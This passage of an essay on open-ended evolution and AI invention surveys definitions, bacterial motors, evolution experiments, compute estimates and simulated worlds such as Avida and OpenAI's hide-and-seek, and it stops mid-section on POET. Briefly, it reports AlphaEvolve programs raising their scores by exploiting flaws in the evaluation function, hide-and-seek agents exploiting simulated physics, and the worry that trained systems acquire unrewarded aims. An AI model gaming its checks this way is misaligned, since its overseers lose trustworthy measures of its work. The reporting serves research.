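# Open-ended evolution and whether AI could invent new technologies, such as nanotechnology, without human-designed plans

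## What is open-ended evolution, and what is the question about invention?

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing new kinds of things instead of settling on one solution. Life on Earth is the standard example. The field of artificial life studies living systems by trying to build lifelike ones in software, hardware or test tubes, and its researchers have tried for more than thirty years to produce open-ended evolution in a computer. AI researchers also work on the problem, because a machine that kept producing new and useful things would be an inventor.

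Natural evolution and human invention are the only two processes with a long record of producing complicated working machines. Without a designer, evolution made rotary motors a few dozen nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across, which turn the tails of swimming bacteria. It never made a rocket in some four billion years, while humans flew one into orbit in 1957, 270 years after Newton published his laws of motion.

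Evolution works by *blind search*. It produces variants without a model of why they might work, and the ones that do better when tried persist. Rocket engineers rely much more on *planned invention*, in which a model of how the world works guides the choice of what to build and which tests to run. The question about invention is which of these an inventive AI would resemble. An AI that worked like evolution would need an environment to try things in and an enormous number of trials, while one that worked like an engineer could manage with far fewer trials but would need a theory good enough to trust. The difference matters most for technologies that nobody has built yet, such as molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of machines to build products by placing atoms or molecules according to a design.

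### Evolution in eight digits

*Open Problems in Artificial Life* (Bedau, McCaskill et al., 2000) traces both biological and cultural evolution to the same three conditions: traits vary, later generations inherit them, and some traits do better than others. A toy program can show all three with a hundred strings of eight digits, each a 0 or a 1. The program gives a string one point for every 1. This scoring rule is its *fitness function*, which determines which variants it keeps. Each round, the program deletes the fifty lowest scorers (selection) and copies the other fifty (inheritance), flipping one digit at random in each copy (variation).

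A string with two 1s has six 0s, so six of its eight possible flips improve it. Once a string has seven 1s, only one flip does. Nothing in the program represents why 1s are good, but the surviving half is soon all 11111111. Every flip then lowers the score, so the program can't produce anything better however long it runs.

Evolutionary algorithms are programs that solve problems in this way. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) complained in *Open-endedness* that these programs typically run for a couple of days and then converge or get stuck, whereas life on Earth looks like one run of a single algorithm that still hasn't finished.

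The toy program can run for ever if its strings are allowed to grow and each digit of length earns a point. Longer strings then beat shorter ones without end, but nobody would call the result inventive. Alastair Channon, an artificial-life researcher, used this example at a 2015 workshop in York to argue that "new adaptive traits keep appearing" is too easy a test. *Open-Ended Evolution* (2016), by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues, reports the workshop's discussions.

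### A goal without an agreed definition

The phrase "open-ended evolution" was in use by the early 1990s, as Soros, Adams and colleagues recount in *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024). Open-ended evolution became an official goal of the field in 2000, when Bedau and colleagues drew up fourteen open problems, modeled on David Hilbert's list for mathematics. The sixth is to determine what is inevitable in the open-ended evolution of life. Under it, they raised the more practical question of whether digital systems have the same potential for evolutionary innovation as physical ones. They noted that many people thought the digital life of the time fell far short.

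Fifteen years later the York participants still had no single definition, and they decided to stop looking for one. They concluded that several kinds of open-ended evolution are worth studying. One is a continuing flow of new adaptations, another is continuing growth in complexity, and a third is repeated "major transitions", in which independent individuals merge into a new sort of individual, as single cells did when they formed animals.

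Despite this tolerance, researchers disagreed about what should count as open-ended evolution. Wolfgang Banzhaf argued that unlimited novelty is enough, because a finite universe cannot support unlimited complexity. Guillaume Beslon and David Ackley cared most about major transitions, but each transition produces larger and fewer individuals, so transitions must eventually stop in any finite world. Channon reasonably wanted to keep complexity out of the definition so that researchers could still ask whether open-ended evolution *causes* complexity to rise.

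The older definitions that Soros and colleagues collected do not work well for the toy program. One, from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry in 1995, requires that the number of possible types far exceed the number of individuals. A string of a hundred digits easily meets this requirement, with about 10^30 possible forms, yet evolution on it still stops, as it does on a string of eight. Another definition, from 2008, requires the possibility of an indefinite increase in complexity. The ever-growing strings meet it if length counts as complexity, but people dispute whether it should.

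Researchers have since reached considerable agreement on the outward signs of open-ended evolution, chiefly adaptive novelty and growing complexity, but much less on the mechanisms that produce them, according to Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*. But in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) still find one camp for which continual novelty is enough and another that insists on complexity. They also point to a weakness in the best-known measure, evolutionary activity statistics, which tracks how long particular components persist in a population. Because someone has to choose those components beforehand, the measure is likely to miss a process that produces new *kinds* of component, which is the process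 most worth detecting.

Counting novelties does not avoid the problem. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes an artificial society of agents that run on large language models (LLMs), AI models trained first to predict text, much of it human-written, and then further for tasks. The agents leave written artifacts behind. In two versions of the experiment, the share of highly novel artifacts was higher than in the others, but these artifacts scored only 0.63 and 0.60 on a combined measure of complexity, compared with 0.73 in the best version. Much of the extra novelty was noise, and later artifacts did not build on it.

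### A definition with an observer in it

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines *open-endedness* so that it no longer requires evolution. Any system, evolving or not, is open-ended if its products stay both new and learnable to an observer.

The definition starts from a stream of artifacts, which might be organisms, aircraft designs or the papers of a research lab. An observer uses the first t artifacts to predict a later one, number T, and ℓ(t, T) is the average error of that prediction. To be open-ended, the stream must meet two conditions.

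- *Novelty.* Freeze the observer's knowledge at t. For any future artifact T there must be a still later one, T′, that is harder to predict: ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- *Learnability.* Now hold the target T fixed and let the observer watch for longer, up to t′ instead of t. The error must fall: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

In physics, for example, a student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find it hard to predict Maxwell's equations and even harder to predict quantum mechanics, but reading the earlier work makes the later work easier to understand.

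Hughes and colleagues test the definition on two televisions. The first shows plain static. No two frames match, but once the observer has learned how the speckles are distributed, the millionth frame is no harder to predict than the thousandth, so static is learnable but not novel. On the second television, someone keeps switching to a new channel with its own arbitrary kind of noise. This stream is novel because each switch can bring a surprise, but it isn't learnable because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

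Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. A stream of new aircraft designs is open-ended to a student of aerospace engineering, but not to a mouse, which cannot learn from it, or to an alien that has mastered aerodynamics, which would not be surprised by it. The answer also depends on how long the observer watches. A person reading increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles might find the series open-ended until their memory fills up and they start forgetting what they learned.

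Taken literally, the two conditions include systems that we wouldn't want to call open-ended. Consider a counter that moves one step up or down at each toss of a coin. After t tosses, the best guess at its future position is its current position, and the average squared error of that guess at toss T is exactly T − t. The error grows as T increases and shrinks as t approaches T, so the counter meets the definition. Hughes and colleagues have a partial reply, which is that the observer picks the measure of error and thereby decides what is interesting, and nobody has to care about the counter. That seems right to me as a matter of common sense, but it means that what counts as open-ended depends largely on the observer rather than the definition.

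Zhu and Van Roy (2026) raise a related objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They argue that a stream can stay novel and learnable while the agent producing it gets no better at anything. They instead measure how much an agent must know about its environment to reach a given level of reward, and they call the environment open-ended if some agent can keep that amount growing in proportion to time. A row of eight slot machines fails because three bits are enough to identify the best one. An endless row of unrelated machines also fails, since an agent that finds a good one learns nothing about the rest, and useful knowledge grows at most with the logarithm of time. In their example of an open-ended environment, the agent can combine infinitely many components. Roughly one in six adds to the reward and the others reduce it, so there is always another good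 one to find and add. Their definition comes closer to what people mean by invention, but so far they have worked it out only for simple choice problems like these.

### What people hand over

Definitions of open-endedness describe what a system produces, while "without human-designed plans" describes what people give it. The phrase is vague because people can supply a goal, the rules of the world, prior knowledge, a verifier (a procedure that reliably tells a good result from a bad one) or the design itself. A system can lack the design and still have the other four.

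AlphaEvolve, a program-writing system from Google DeepMind, is an example of this. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as essentially an evolutionary system: it keeps a population of computer programs, scores them, and uses an LLM to write variants of them. Suppose a user wants progress on the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The answer is six for coins on a table, but mostly unknown in spaces of many dimensions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) lists what the user must provide: a problem statement, an initial program and an evaluation function. Everything else the system works with comes from the LLM and the programming language.

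| Input | AlphaEvolve on the kissing problem |
|---|---|
| Goal | The problem statement: fit in more spheres |
| Rules of the world | Python and the geometry of the space |
| Prior knowledge | The LLM's training text and the user's expert advice |
| Verifier | The evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify |
| Design | None, beyond a naive program to start from |

If AlphaEvolve finds a better arrangement, no human designed that arrangement, but humans did nearly everything else. When the LLM proposes a change, it draws on the parent programs and on what people have written about similar problems, unlike a blind search that flips digits in a string.

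The verifier deserves more suspicion than the other inputs. Every evolutionary program has a fitness function, but a fitness function is a verifier only if a high score reliably means a good result. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports that AlphaEvolve's programs sometimes score higher without solving the problem, for instance by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluation function mishandles.

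Other methods divide the inputs differently. A simulation is a program that computes what happens in an artificial world, and its author writes the rules. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and shifts towards those that earn more of a numerical reward, so whoever sets the reward supplies the goal. Self-play is reinforcement learning against copies of oneself, so the opposition improves along with the learner. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used self-play to find moves that professionals would rarely play, and beat professionals with them. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers, but only narrowly, because people invented the game and its fixed rules made the search manageable. In natural evolution, physics set the rules, selection depended on survival, and people supplied none of the five inputs.

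Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, rank AI systems by how much of this humans still provide. On the lowest level, a system answers a question and stops. One level up, where they place AlphaEvolve, a system repeatedly improves its answers against a fixed verifier. Systems on the next level can also build some reusable concepts, but people still choose the task and the standard of success. A system at the top level would decide which problems are worth attacking, invent the concepts it needs and revise its own standards, but they found no such system in July 2026.

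Their explanation is based on verification, which can be difficult in two ways. Sometimes everyone knows what success would look like, but the test is slow or expensive, as with a drug that needs years of trials. In other cases, no present test could show an idea's value because its uses depend on problems that nobody can yet state, as was true of the concept of entropy. A new molecular machine mostly presents the first difficulty, since people can specify what it should do and the hard part is finding out whether a proposed molecule does it. An AI given the goal, the known physics and chemistry, and access to a laboratory, but no blueprint, would therefore face a much easier task than evolution did, and it would still be inventing without a human-designed plan.

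## What has natural evolution invented, and what has it missed?

Evolution had none of those advantages, yet it produced the molecular machines found in every living cell. A *molecular machine* is a molecule or group of molecules whose parts move in a controlled way to do a job. Two such machines spin like electric motors. Biologists can describe in detail how both work and, with less certainty, where their parts came from.

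### Two rotary motors

Almost every organism has ATP synthase, a machine roughly ten nanometres across that makes ATP, the small molecule cells use as fuel. *Correlation between the numbers of rotation steps* describes it as two motors on a common shaft. One sits in a membrane that has more protons (hydrogen nuclei) on one side than on the other. Protons flow through this motor to the side with fewer, turning a ring of proteins. The ring turns the shaft, whose far end sticks into the other motor, a fixed barrel of six proteins. The shaft is lopsided, so as it rotates it forces three pockets in the barrel to change shape in turn. Each pocket takes in the two ingredients of ATP, joins them and releases the product, so each full turn of the shaft makes three molecules of ATP. When the flow of protons is weak, the machine runs backwards, with the barrel breaking down ATP and the ring pumping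 protons back across the membrane.

The shaft of ATP synthase turns about a hundred times a second. A 70-kilogram person makes about two million kilograms of ATP in 75 years, according to *Role of Charged Residues in the Catalytic Sites*, which is slightly more than their own weight every day. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* puts the machine's efficiency near 100%. Biochemists had inferred the rotation before anyone saw it. In 1997 Noji and colleagues attached a fluorescent filament, 2.6 thousandths of a millimetre long, to the shaft of a single barrel and watched it spin. *Thermodynamics and kinetics of the FoF1-ATPase* calls the experiment "stunningly conceived and executed".

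The bacterial flagellar motor, which turns the swimming tail (the flagellum), is larger, at around 45 nanometres. Its rotor sits inside a ring of stator units, the fixed parts that drive it. *Evolution and structural diversity of the MotAB stator* explains that each unit usually consists of five copies of one protein and two of another, which together form a channel. Protons, or sodium ions in some species, flow through the channel and turn the rotor. In the gut bacterium *E. coli*, the motor reaches about 300 turns a second. Under a heavy load it converts most of the energy of the ion flow into work, but the tail loses nearly all of that work stirring the water.

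Evolution has also produced stronger flagellar motors. Chaban, Coleman and Beeby (2018), in *Evolution of higher torque in Campylobacter-type bacterial flagellar motors*, counted about twelve stator units in many bacteria but about seventeen in *Campylobacter* and its relatives. The extra units sit in a wider ring, where they have more leverage.

### Parts that first did other jobs

The flagellum resembles an outboard motor, and half a motor is useless, so it is fair to ask how a blind search could have built a whole one. *The architecture, assembly, and evolution of a complex flagellar motor* describes how the flagellum's complexity made its origin a matter of public dispute in 2005. Evolution could not have tried every possibility. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived, whereas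 a small protein of a hundred amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences.

Biologists answer that the parts came from older structures that had their own functions. Such a structure is a *stepping stone*, an intermediate form that survives because it is already useful and that makes a later invention reachable.

The stator units provide some of the best evidence. Bacteria have another ion-powered device, ExbBD, which supplies energy for moving nutrients through the cell's outer membrane. Like the stator units, it is built from five proteins of one kind and two of another. Ridone and Baker spliced pieces of the two devices together in fourteen ways and put the hybrids into *E. coli*. Only one hybrid let the bacteria swim, and three further small changes made it work better. Manson (2024), in *A very versatile molecular machine*, takes this as a sign that both devices descend from one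 ancestor. Splicing two unrelated machines together in fourteen ways would be unlikely to produce even one working hybrid.

The rest of the flagellum probably began as a secretion system, a channel through which cells export proteins. According to *Loss of the Bacterial Flagellar Motor Switch Complex upon Cell Lysis*, bacteria added the rod, hook and tail later, as genes duplicated and the copies diverged. The same paper places the flagellum before the similar syringe that some bacteria use to inject toxins into other cells. If so, the syringe is not the motor's ancestor, although popular accounts often say it is, and biologists have to infer the original exporter from its descendants.

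ATP synthase probably evolved in a similar way, when two proteins with separate functions joined. The barrel still splits ATP on its own when detached from the membrane. Rotary propulsion evolved more than once. Archaea, single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria, swim with rotating tails that seem to have evolved from hair-like fibres on the cell surface.

### An invention under observation

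Nobody watched any of this happen, but researchers have watched bacteria evolve a smaller invention. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same ancestor. Every day since then, researchers have moved one hundredth of each population to fresh broth, where it multiplies about a hundredfold before the food runs out. The broth contains a little glucose and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. The team also freezes samples at regular intervals so it can revive old generations.

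After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve *E. coli* populations began to grow on the citrate. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that its descendants took over the flask and diversified. After thirty years, none of the other eleven populations had evolved the same ability. The change reused a gene that *E. coli* already had, for a protein that brings citrate into the cell. The bacterium normally switches this gene on only when oxygen is absent, but an accidental duplication of DNA put a copy next to a switch that works in oxygen.

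Zachary Blount, working with Lenski, tested whether that population was merely lucky by thawing cells from different points in its history and letting them evolve again. He reported in 2008 that cells from after roughly generation 20,000 sometimes evolved the ability to use citrate again, while the original ancestor and the earlier cells never did, in trials that involved trillions of them. If one rare accident had been enough, the ancestor should have had the same chance, so some earlier mutations must have prepared the population for the change.

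*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* uses the term "historical contingency" for mutations that help only when certain others are already in place. It reports that such dependence is common in starving *E. coli*, even though separate populations also evolve in strikingly parallel ways. Leon and colleagues conclude that competition also mattered, because the population had to keep its potential to adapt until competition subsided.

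Evolution does not always find useful adaptations, even over many generations. In the long-term E. coli evolution experiment, all twelve populations received citrate, a potential food, every day for thirty years, but only one evolved the ability to grow on it when oxygen is present.

### The missing wheel

No large animal has evolved wheels and axles, and no species except humans has built a radio, smelted metal or flown itself to orbit. Evolution may have missed an invention for any of three reasons, which are easy to confuse. The invention may lack *useful intermediates*, so a half-finished version would not help the organism. It may lack *selection pressure*, because even the finished version would not help the organism leave more offspring. Or organisms may lack the *materials or energy* to make it.

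The usual explanation for why animals lack wheels is that the intermediate forms would be at a disadvantage. Richard Dawkins argued that engineers can see the solution, but evolution can't reach it because a partial wheel is worse than a leg. A living wheel would also need blood, and blood vessels can't cross a joint that turns forever without twisting. Muscles attach to both sides of a joint, so they can't directly drive continuous rotation either. Bacteria avoid these problems because they are so small that nutrients diffuse to where the cell needs them.

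The materials problem is less severe than it looks, because an animal could in principle grow a wheel of dead material, such as the keratin in hooves, that needs no blood supply. Clams and some snails already have a freely rotating rod of nonliving material in their digestive system, called the crystalline style. Tiny beating hairs spin the rod, which reels in strings of mucus and slowly dissolves to release enzymes.

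Selection pressure probably matters more than either. A wheel meets five to eight times as much resistance on medium to hard soil as on concrete, and even more on sand. It also struggles with any obstacle taller than about 40% of its height. In water, a ship's propeller is around 60% efficient, compared with 96% or more for a flexible fin that beats from side to side. People in the Middle East and North Africa already had good wheels, so materials and intermediates were not a problem, but they largely gave up wheels for camels after the Roman Empire collapsed and its roads decayed.

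### The missing rocket

Squid evolved jet propulsion, which is partway to a rocket. They draw water into a body cavity and squeeze it out through a funnel, and some species jet hard enough to leave the sea and glide for tens of metres. The intermediate stages were useful because the same flow of water brings oxygen to the gills. But unlike a rocket, which has to carry its propellant, a squid collects it from its surroundings.

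The bombardier beetle evolved an onboard chemical reaction that drives a jet. It stores hydrogen peroxide, an oxidizer, and a fuel called hydroquinone, pushes them into a thick-walled chamber with enzymes, and fires the nearly boiling result at attackers in rapid pulses. Britain's Black Arrow rocket used the same oxidizer to burn kerosene.

The beetle's spray is far too slow to propel a rocket into orbit. A rocket's gain in speed is v × ln(m₀/m₁), where v is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with propellant and m₁ its mass without. The spray leaves at about 10 metres a second. If half the beetle's weight were propellant and it fired it all straight down, it would gain 7 metres a second, enough to rise about two and a half metres without air resistance, which is lower than wings could take it. Orbital speed is about 7,800 metres a second, and reaching it with the beetle's exhaust would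 require m₀ to be 10^339 times m₁. With an exhaust speed of 3,000 metres a second, typical of a good chemical engine, the ratio falls to about thirteen, before allowing for drag and gravity.

Only the early steps along this path are therefore useful to the beetle. Somewhat hotter, faster spray may hurt a predator more, but the beetle would stop benefiting long before the exhaust was fast enough for spaceflight. Body fat holds nearly as much energy per kilogram as kerosene, so energy is not the obstacle. Materials are a more serious problem, since a rocket's combustion chamber reaches around 3,000 °C and no known organism grows above about 122 °C. An animal might still secrete a heat-resistant lining, as a snail secretes its shell. But no such adaptation could make up for the lack of selection pressure. Orbit contains no food or mates, so an animal that got there would leave no offspring.

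The other two absences, smelting and radio, have different causes. The decisive obstacle to smelting is heat. Organisms handle metals constantly, and some bacteria grow magnetic crystals of iron oxide inside themselves, but they do it atom by atom in water, while extracting copper from ore in a furnace takes more than 1,000 °C. Radio probably never evolved because it lacked useful intermediate stages. Eyes helped animals find things in sunlight long before any animal signalled with light, but a radio receiver would have had little to detect before transmitters existed.

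### The indirect route

Evolution produced rockets, radios and steel indirectly, by producing human brains. Selection presumably favored abilities that helped with tools, hunting and dealing with other people. Although it never favored understanding orbits, those abilities turned out to be general enough for rocketry once people could write down what they had learned.

This second stage was very fast. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, or some 12,000 generations, less than half the number that Lenski's bacteria needed to start eating citrate. The first satellite came about eleven generations after Newton's laws. Human genes hardly changed in that time, while knowledge accumulated.

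This means that a simulated world could produce rockets without rewarding them, if it rewarded something else and happened to produce a general inventor. (Writers on AI danger use the same history to argue that a trained system may end up with aims its training never rewarded.) But such an inventor may be extraordinarily unlikely to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every civilization that evolved will find that evolution produced intelligence on its planet, however rare such planets are. Even if the odds were one in 10^1000, those observers would see what people see on Earth.

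How much this weakens the evidence depends on an unsettled question in philosophy. Under one view, the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favor hypotheses on which more observers like them exist, so it looks likely that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the fossil record. Shulman and Bostrom find that, under the common alternatives, the record is compatible with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, though it rules out many particular ways it could be hard. Traits that evolved independently on several branches help here, because observers needed only their own branch to succeed. The swimming motor provides this kind of evidence because it appeared separately in bacteria and archaea, but rocket-building does not, since it appeared only once.

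### What a rerun would cost

Several people have estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the evolution of intelligence. The best-known estimate comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might transform the world, written while she was a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She treats the average ancestor with a nervous system as a tiny worm whose brain performs about 10^4 operations a second. She assumes that about 10^21 of these animals were alive at any time, over about 10^16 seconds. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^41 operations.

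Shulman and Bostrom had counted neurons instead. They allowed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons. They calculated that a computer would need to run at between 10^31 and 10^44 operations a second to simulate a billion years of these neurons' activity in one year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the total is between about 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations. The low end looks like a mistake, because their least demanding model of a neuron needs about one operation a second, which would make the lowest rate 10^34 and the lowest total 3 × 10^41, close to Cotra's.

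Both estimates leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that a program learning Go must compute the board as well as the player. He suggests the video game Minecraft, at about 500 billion operations a second, as an example of a world that takes little computation to simulate. One copy running throughout Cotra's 10^16 seconds would add only 5 × 10^27 operations, which is negligible, but it could hardly hold 10^21 worms. If every worm had its own copy, the total would be 5 × 10^48 operations, fifty million times Cotra's figure.

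In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to find the least detailed simulated world that would be sufficient, but gave up after about fifteen hours and collected other people's estimates instead. The blogger meanderingmoose proposed simulating the whole Earth at the level of molecules, using 10^60 operations. Ege Erdil calculated how much computation the sunlight reaching Earth could have powered at the theoretical limit of efficiency, and got 10^45. Ahuja and Schmidt redid that calculation with the efficiency of the human body and got 2 × 10^40. Their version is a sensible check on how much computing animals did, but it is little help in estimating how much a simulation would need, because a computer would also have to simulate the environment.

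| Estimate | What it counts | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Sunlight used as efficiently as a human body uses energy | 2 × 10^40 |
| Cotra | Worm-sized brains | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Neurons, in varying detail | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Erdil | Sunlight used at the theoretical limit | 10^45 |
| meanderingmoose | Every molecule on Earth | 10^60 |

A rerun could also be much more efficient than the original. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of it consists of contests between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could avoid much of this waste and use an artificial world designed to reward intelligence, but they can't tell whether the efficiency gain would be a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or 10^25.

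The estimates based on brains have a bigger gap when applied to the invention of molecular machines. They start with the first neurons, which appeared less than a billion years ago, long after ATP synthase and the flagellar motor. Shulman and Bostrom deliberately exclude the earlier evolution because a programmer who wants intelligence can use a computer and skip the chemistry of cells, but anyone who wanted to evolve that chemistry could not skip it. About 5 × 10^30 bacteria and archaea are alive today. If that number had been constant for three billion years, simulating them all at one operation per cell per second, far fewer than a realistic simulation would need, would take about 5 × 10^47 operations.

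The largest AI training runs have used far less computation than any of these totals. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Cotra's total is about 10^14 times larger than that. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, closing the gap would take twenty years, if chips and electricity allowed it.

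AI developers have not waited until they could repeat the evolution of the brain, because language models can learn from what people have already written. Cotra gave the evolutionary figure only 10% of the weight in her forecast, which centered on the 2050s, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that even that date is now implausibly late.

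## How far have simulated evolution and competition got?

Researchers have been evolving and training artificial creatures since about 1990, in worlds far too small to come close to rerunning the history of life. The creatures have often surprised them, but none of these worlds has kept producing new kinds of thing as life on Earth has. They stopped at different points, probably for different reasons.

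### Parasites in a computer's memory

The ecologist Thomas Ray built one of the first such worlds, Tierra, in the early 1990s. It contained short computer programs that copied themselves, with occasional errors, into free stretches of memory. The programs competed for memory and processor time, and when the memory filled up, the system deleted some of them, mostly the oldest. Programs that copied themselves faster left more copies, so selection came from survival alone, without a fitness function to score them.

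Ray's first program was 80 instructions long. Shorter ones soon spread because they took less time to copy. The programs also evolved relationships that Ray had not designed. Some, about 45 instructions long, were parasites that had lost their copying code and ran a neighbor's instead. Hosts that parasites could not use evolved next, followed by programs that captured a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves.

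Tierra's populations nevertheless eventually repeat themselves or stop changing. When the researcher Russell Standish measured the complexity of its organisms, he found that it had not grown. This is not very surprising, since a Tierran program only had to copy itself, and it could usually do that better by getting shorter.

### A function that needed stepping stones

Avida is a later system of the same type, in which programs can also earn processor time by performing calculations. Richard Lenski, who started the long experiment with *E. coli*, used Avida to study how blind search arrives at a complicated function that is useless until every part is in place. The flagellum raises the same puzzle, but in Avida the researchers could record every ancestor. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes the results.

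The world was a grid with room for 3,600 programs, and each new program overwrote either its parent or a neighbor. Each program was a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing, which left room for new functions to evolve. Copying produced roughly one mutation for every four or five births.

A program could speed itself up by reading two strings of 32 digits, each a 0 or a 1, and outputting the correct result of any of nine logic functions. AND, for instance, gives a 1 wherever both strings have a 1. The hardest function, EQU ("equals"), gives a 1 wherever the two strings agree. The only logic instruction available was NAND, which gives a 0 where both strings have a 1 and a 1 everywhere else. Programs had to build all the other functions from NANDs, and EQU takes at least five. An output with even one wrong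 digit brought no increase in speed.

Performing a function multiplied a program's energy supply by 2^n, where n is the smallest number of NANDs needed to compute it. The factor was 2 for the easiest functions and 32 for EQU. The bonuses multiplied together, so a program that performed all nine functions got 2^25, or about 33 million, times as much energy as one of the same length that performed none.

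When all nine functions were rewarded, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. Lenski and colleagues then ran another 50 populations, keeping the reward for EQU but removing the rewards for the eight simpler functions. None of these populations evolved EQU, even though their programs stayed smaller and reproduced faster, so that each population went through an average of 21.5 million genomes, compared with 12.2 million in the first experiment.

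A rough calculation helps explain the failure. The researchers wrote their own EQU program in 19 instructions, and the ancestor already had three of them in usable form, so sixteen mutations could in principle have produced EQU. The odds of filling sixteen particular places correctly by chance are one in 26^16, or about one in 4 × 10^22. Many other programs also perform EQU, so the true odds are better, but evidently not good enough for 20 million tries. When the simpler functions are rewarded, selection preserves each partial success and the search continues from there.

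Lenski and colleagues also tried withholding rewards for just one or two of the simpler functions, in 36 combinations with ten populations each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34%, compared with 46% in the original experiment, a difference that could easily be chance. It evolved at least once under every combination, so no particular simpler function had to be rewarded, as long as enough of them were.

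In one population, the line of descent leading to EQU had changed 111 times by the time a program could perform the function. Of those changes, 45 were improvements, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. The last change altered a single instruction, but the finished function needed 35 of the program's 60 instructions, and disabling any one of them destroyed it. The function had evolved by small steps, and 22 of the 35 instructions also served simpler functions, but someone who saw only the finished program might well have concluded that it could not have evolved that way.

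The mutation just before the last one broke the program's NAND function and cut its fitness by more than half, and only two individuals ever carried it. But when the researchers reversed it in the first program that performed EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU. Three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU depended in this way on a harmful mutation one step earlier, so a search that rejected every harmful mutation would have missed those routes.

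Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a function that simpler useful functions lead up to. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such steps. They are right about evolution, but it matters for the question of invention that people supplied the steps. The researchers chose nine functions that could be built from the same basic parts and set larger rewards for the harder ones. By its 306th change, the lineage described above performed all nine, so there were no new functions left to reward.

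### Hide-and-seek

Competition can produce increasingly hard problems without anyone planning them, because whenever one side improves, the other side's task gets harder. Researchers call the resulting series of problems an *autocurriculum*. Tierra's hosts and parasites produced a short one. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a longer one that arose in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game.

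The players were neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. They learned by self-play, as AlphaGo did, rather than by evolution. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared a simulated arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine boxes. Players could move, grab an object, or lock it so that the other team couldn't move it. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers had to stand still for the first 96. At each step after that, the hiders gained a point if the seekers could see none of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers' score was the reverse, and using boxes or ramps did not itself affect either team's score.

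| Games played | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Running away and chasing |
| 25 million | Hiders | Building a fort from boxes and locking it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Moving a ramp to the fort and jumping in |
| 110 million | Hiders | Locking the ramps at the far edge of the arena |
| 380 million | Seekers | Climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the fort |
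| 458 million | Hiders | Locking every box before building |

The last count comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others from the researchers' own paper.

Baker's team had expected the fourth strategy to be the last. The fifth, which they called box surfing, works only because of a quirk in the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, so if it holds the box it is standing on, the box moves with it, which wouldn't happen for a person standing on a crate. Some hiders also fled the arena, shielding themselves with boxes, and other agents exploited small errors in the simulated physics. OpenAI wrote in its post about the project that agents quite often find such unintended uses for an environment. These tricks are examples of the *reality gap*, the difference between a simulation and the world, which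 makes designs that work in one fail in the other.

Danny Lange, an AI executive at the video game company Unity, wondered in Quanta Magazine whether such agents would one day invent a ladder. These agents could not have done so, because they had no action for joining two objects or changing an object's shape.

Their skills were also tied to the game. Baker and colleagues retrained the agents on five new tasks with similar objects, and on three of them the agents did slightly better than networks trained from scratch. On another, building a shelter around a post, they learned a little more slowly than those networks, even though hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. The researchers suspect that the skills had become too entangled with one another to reuse. They also acknowledged that this world allows only a limited range of strategies and that agents in it would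 probably never get past the sixth strategy.

### Evolving the problems as well

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, argued that two programs competing at a fixed task such as Go can push each other to get better and better at it, but will never write poetry or invent mathematics that way. POET, an algorithm they developed at Uber AI Labs, therefore evolves the problems along with the solvers.

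The problems were obstacle courses for a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world. POET begins with a flat course and one untrained walker, and then repeats three steps:

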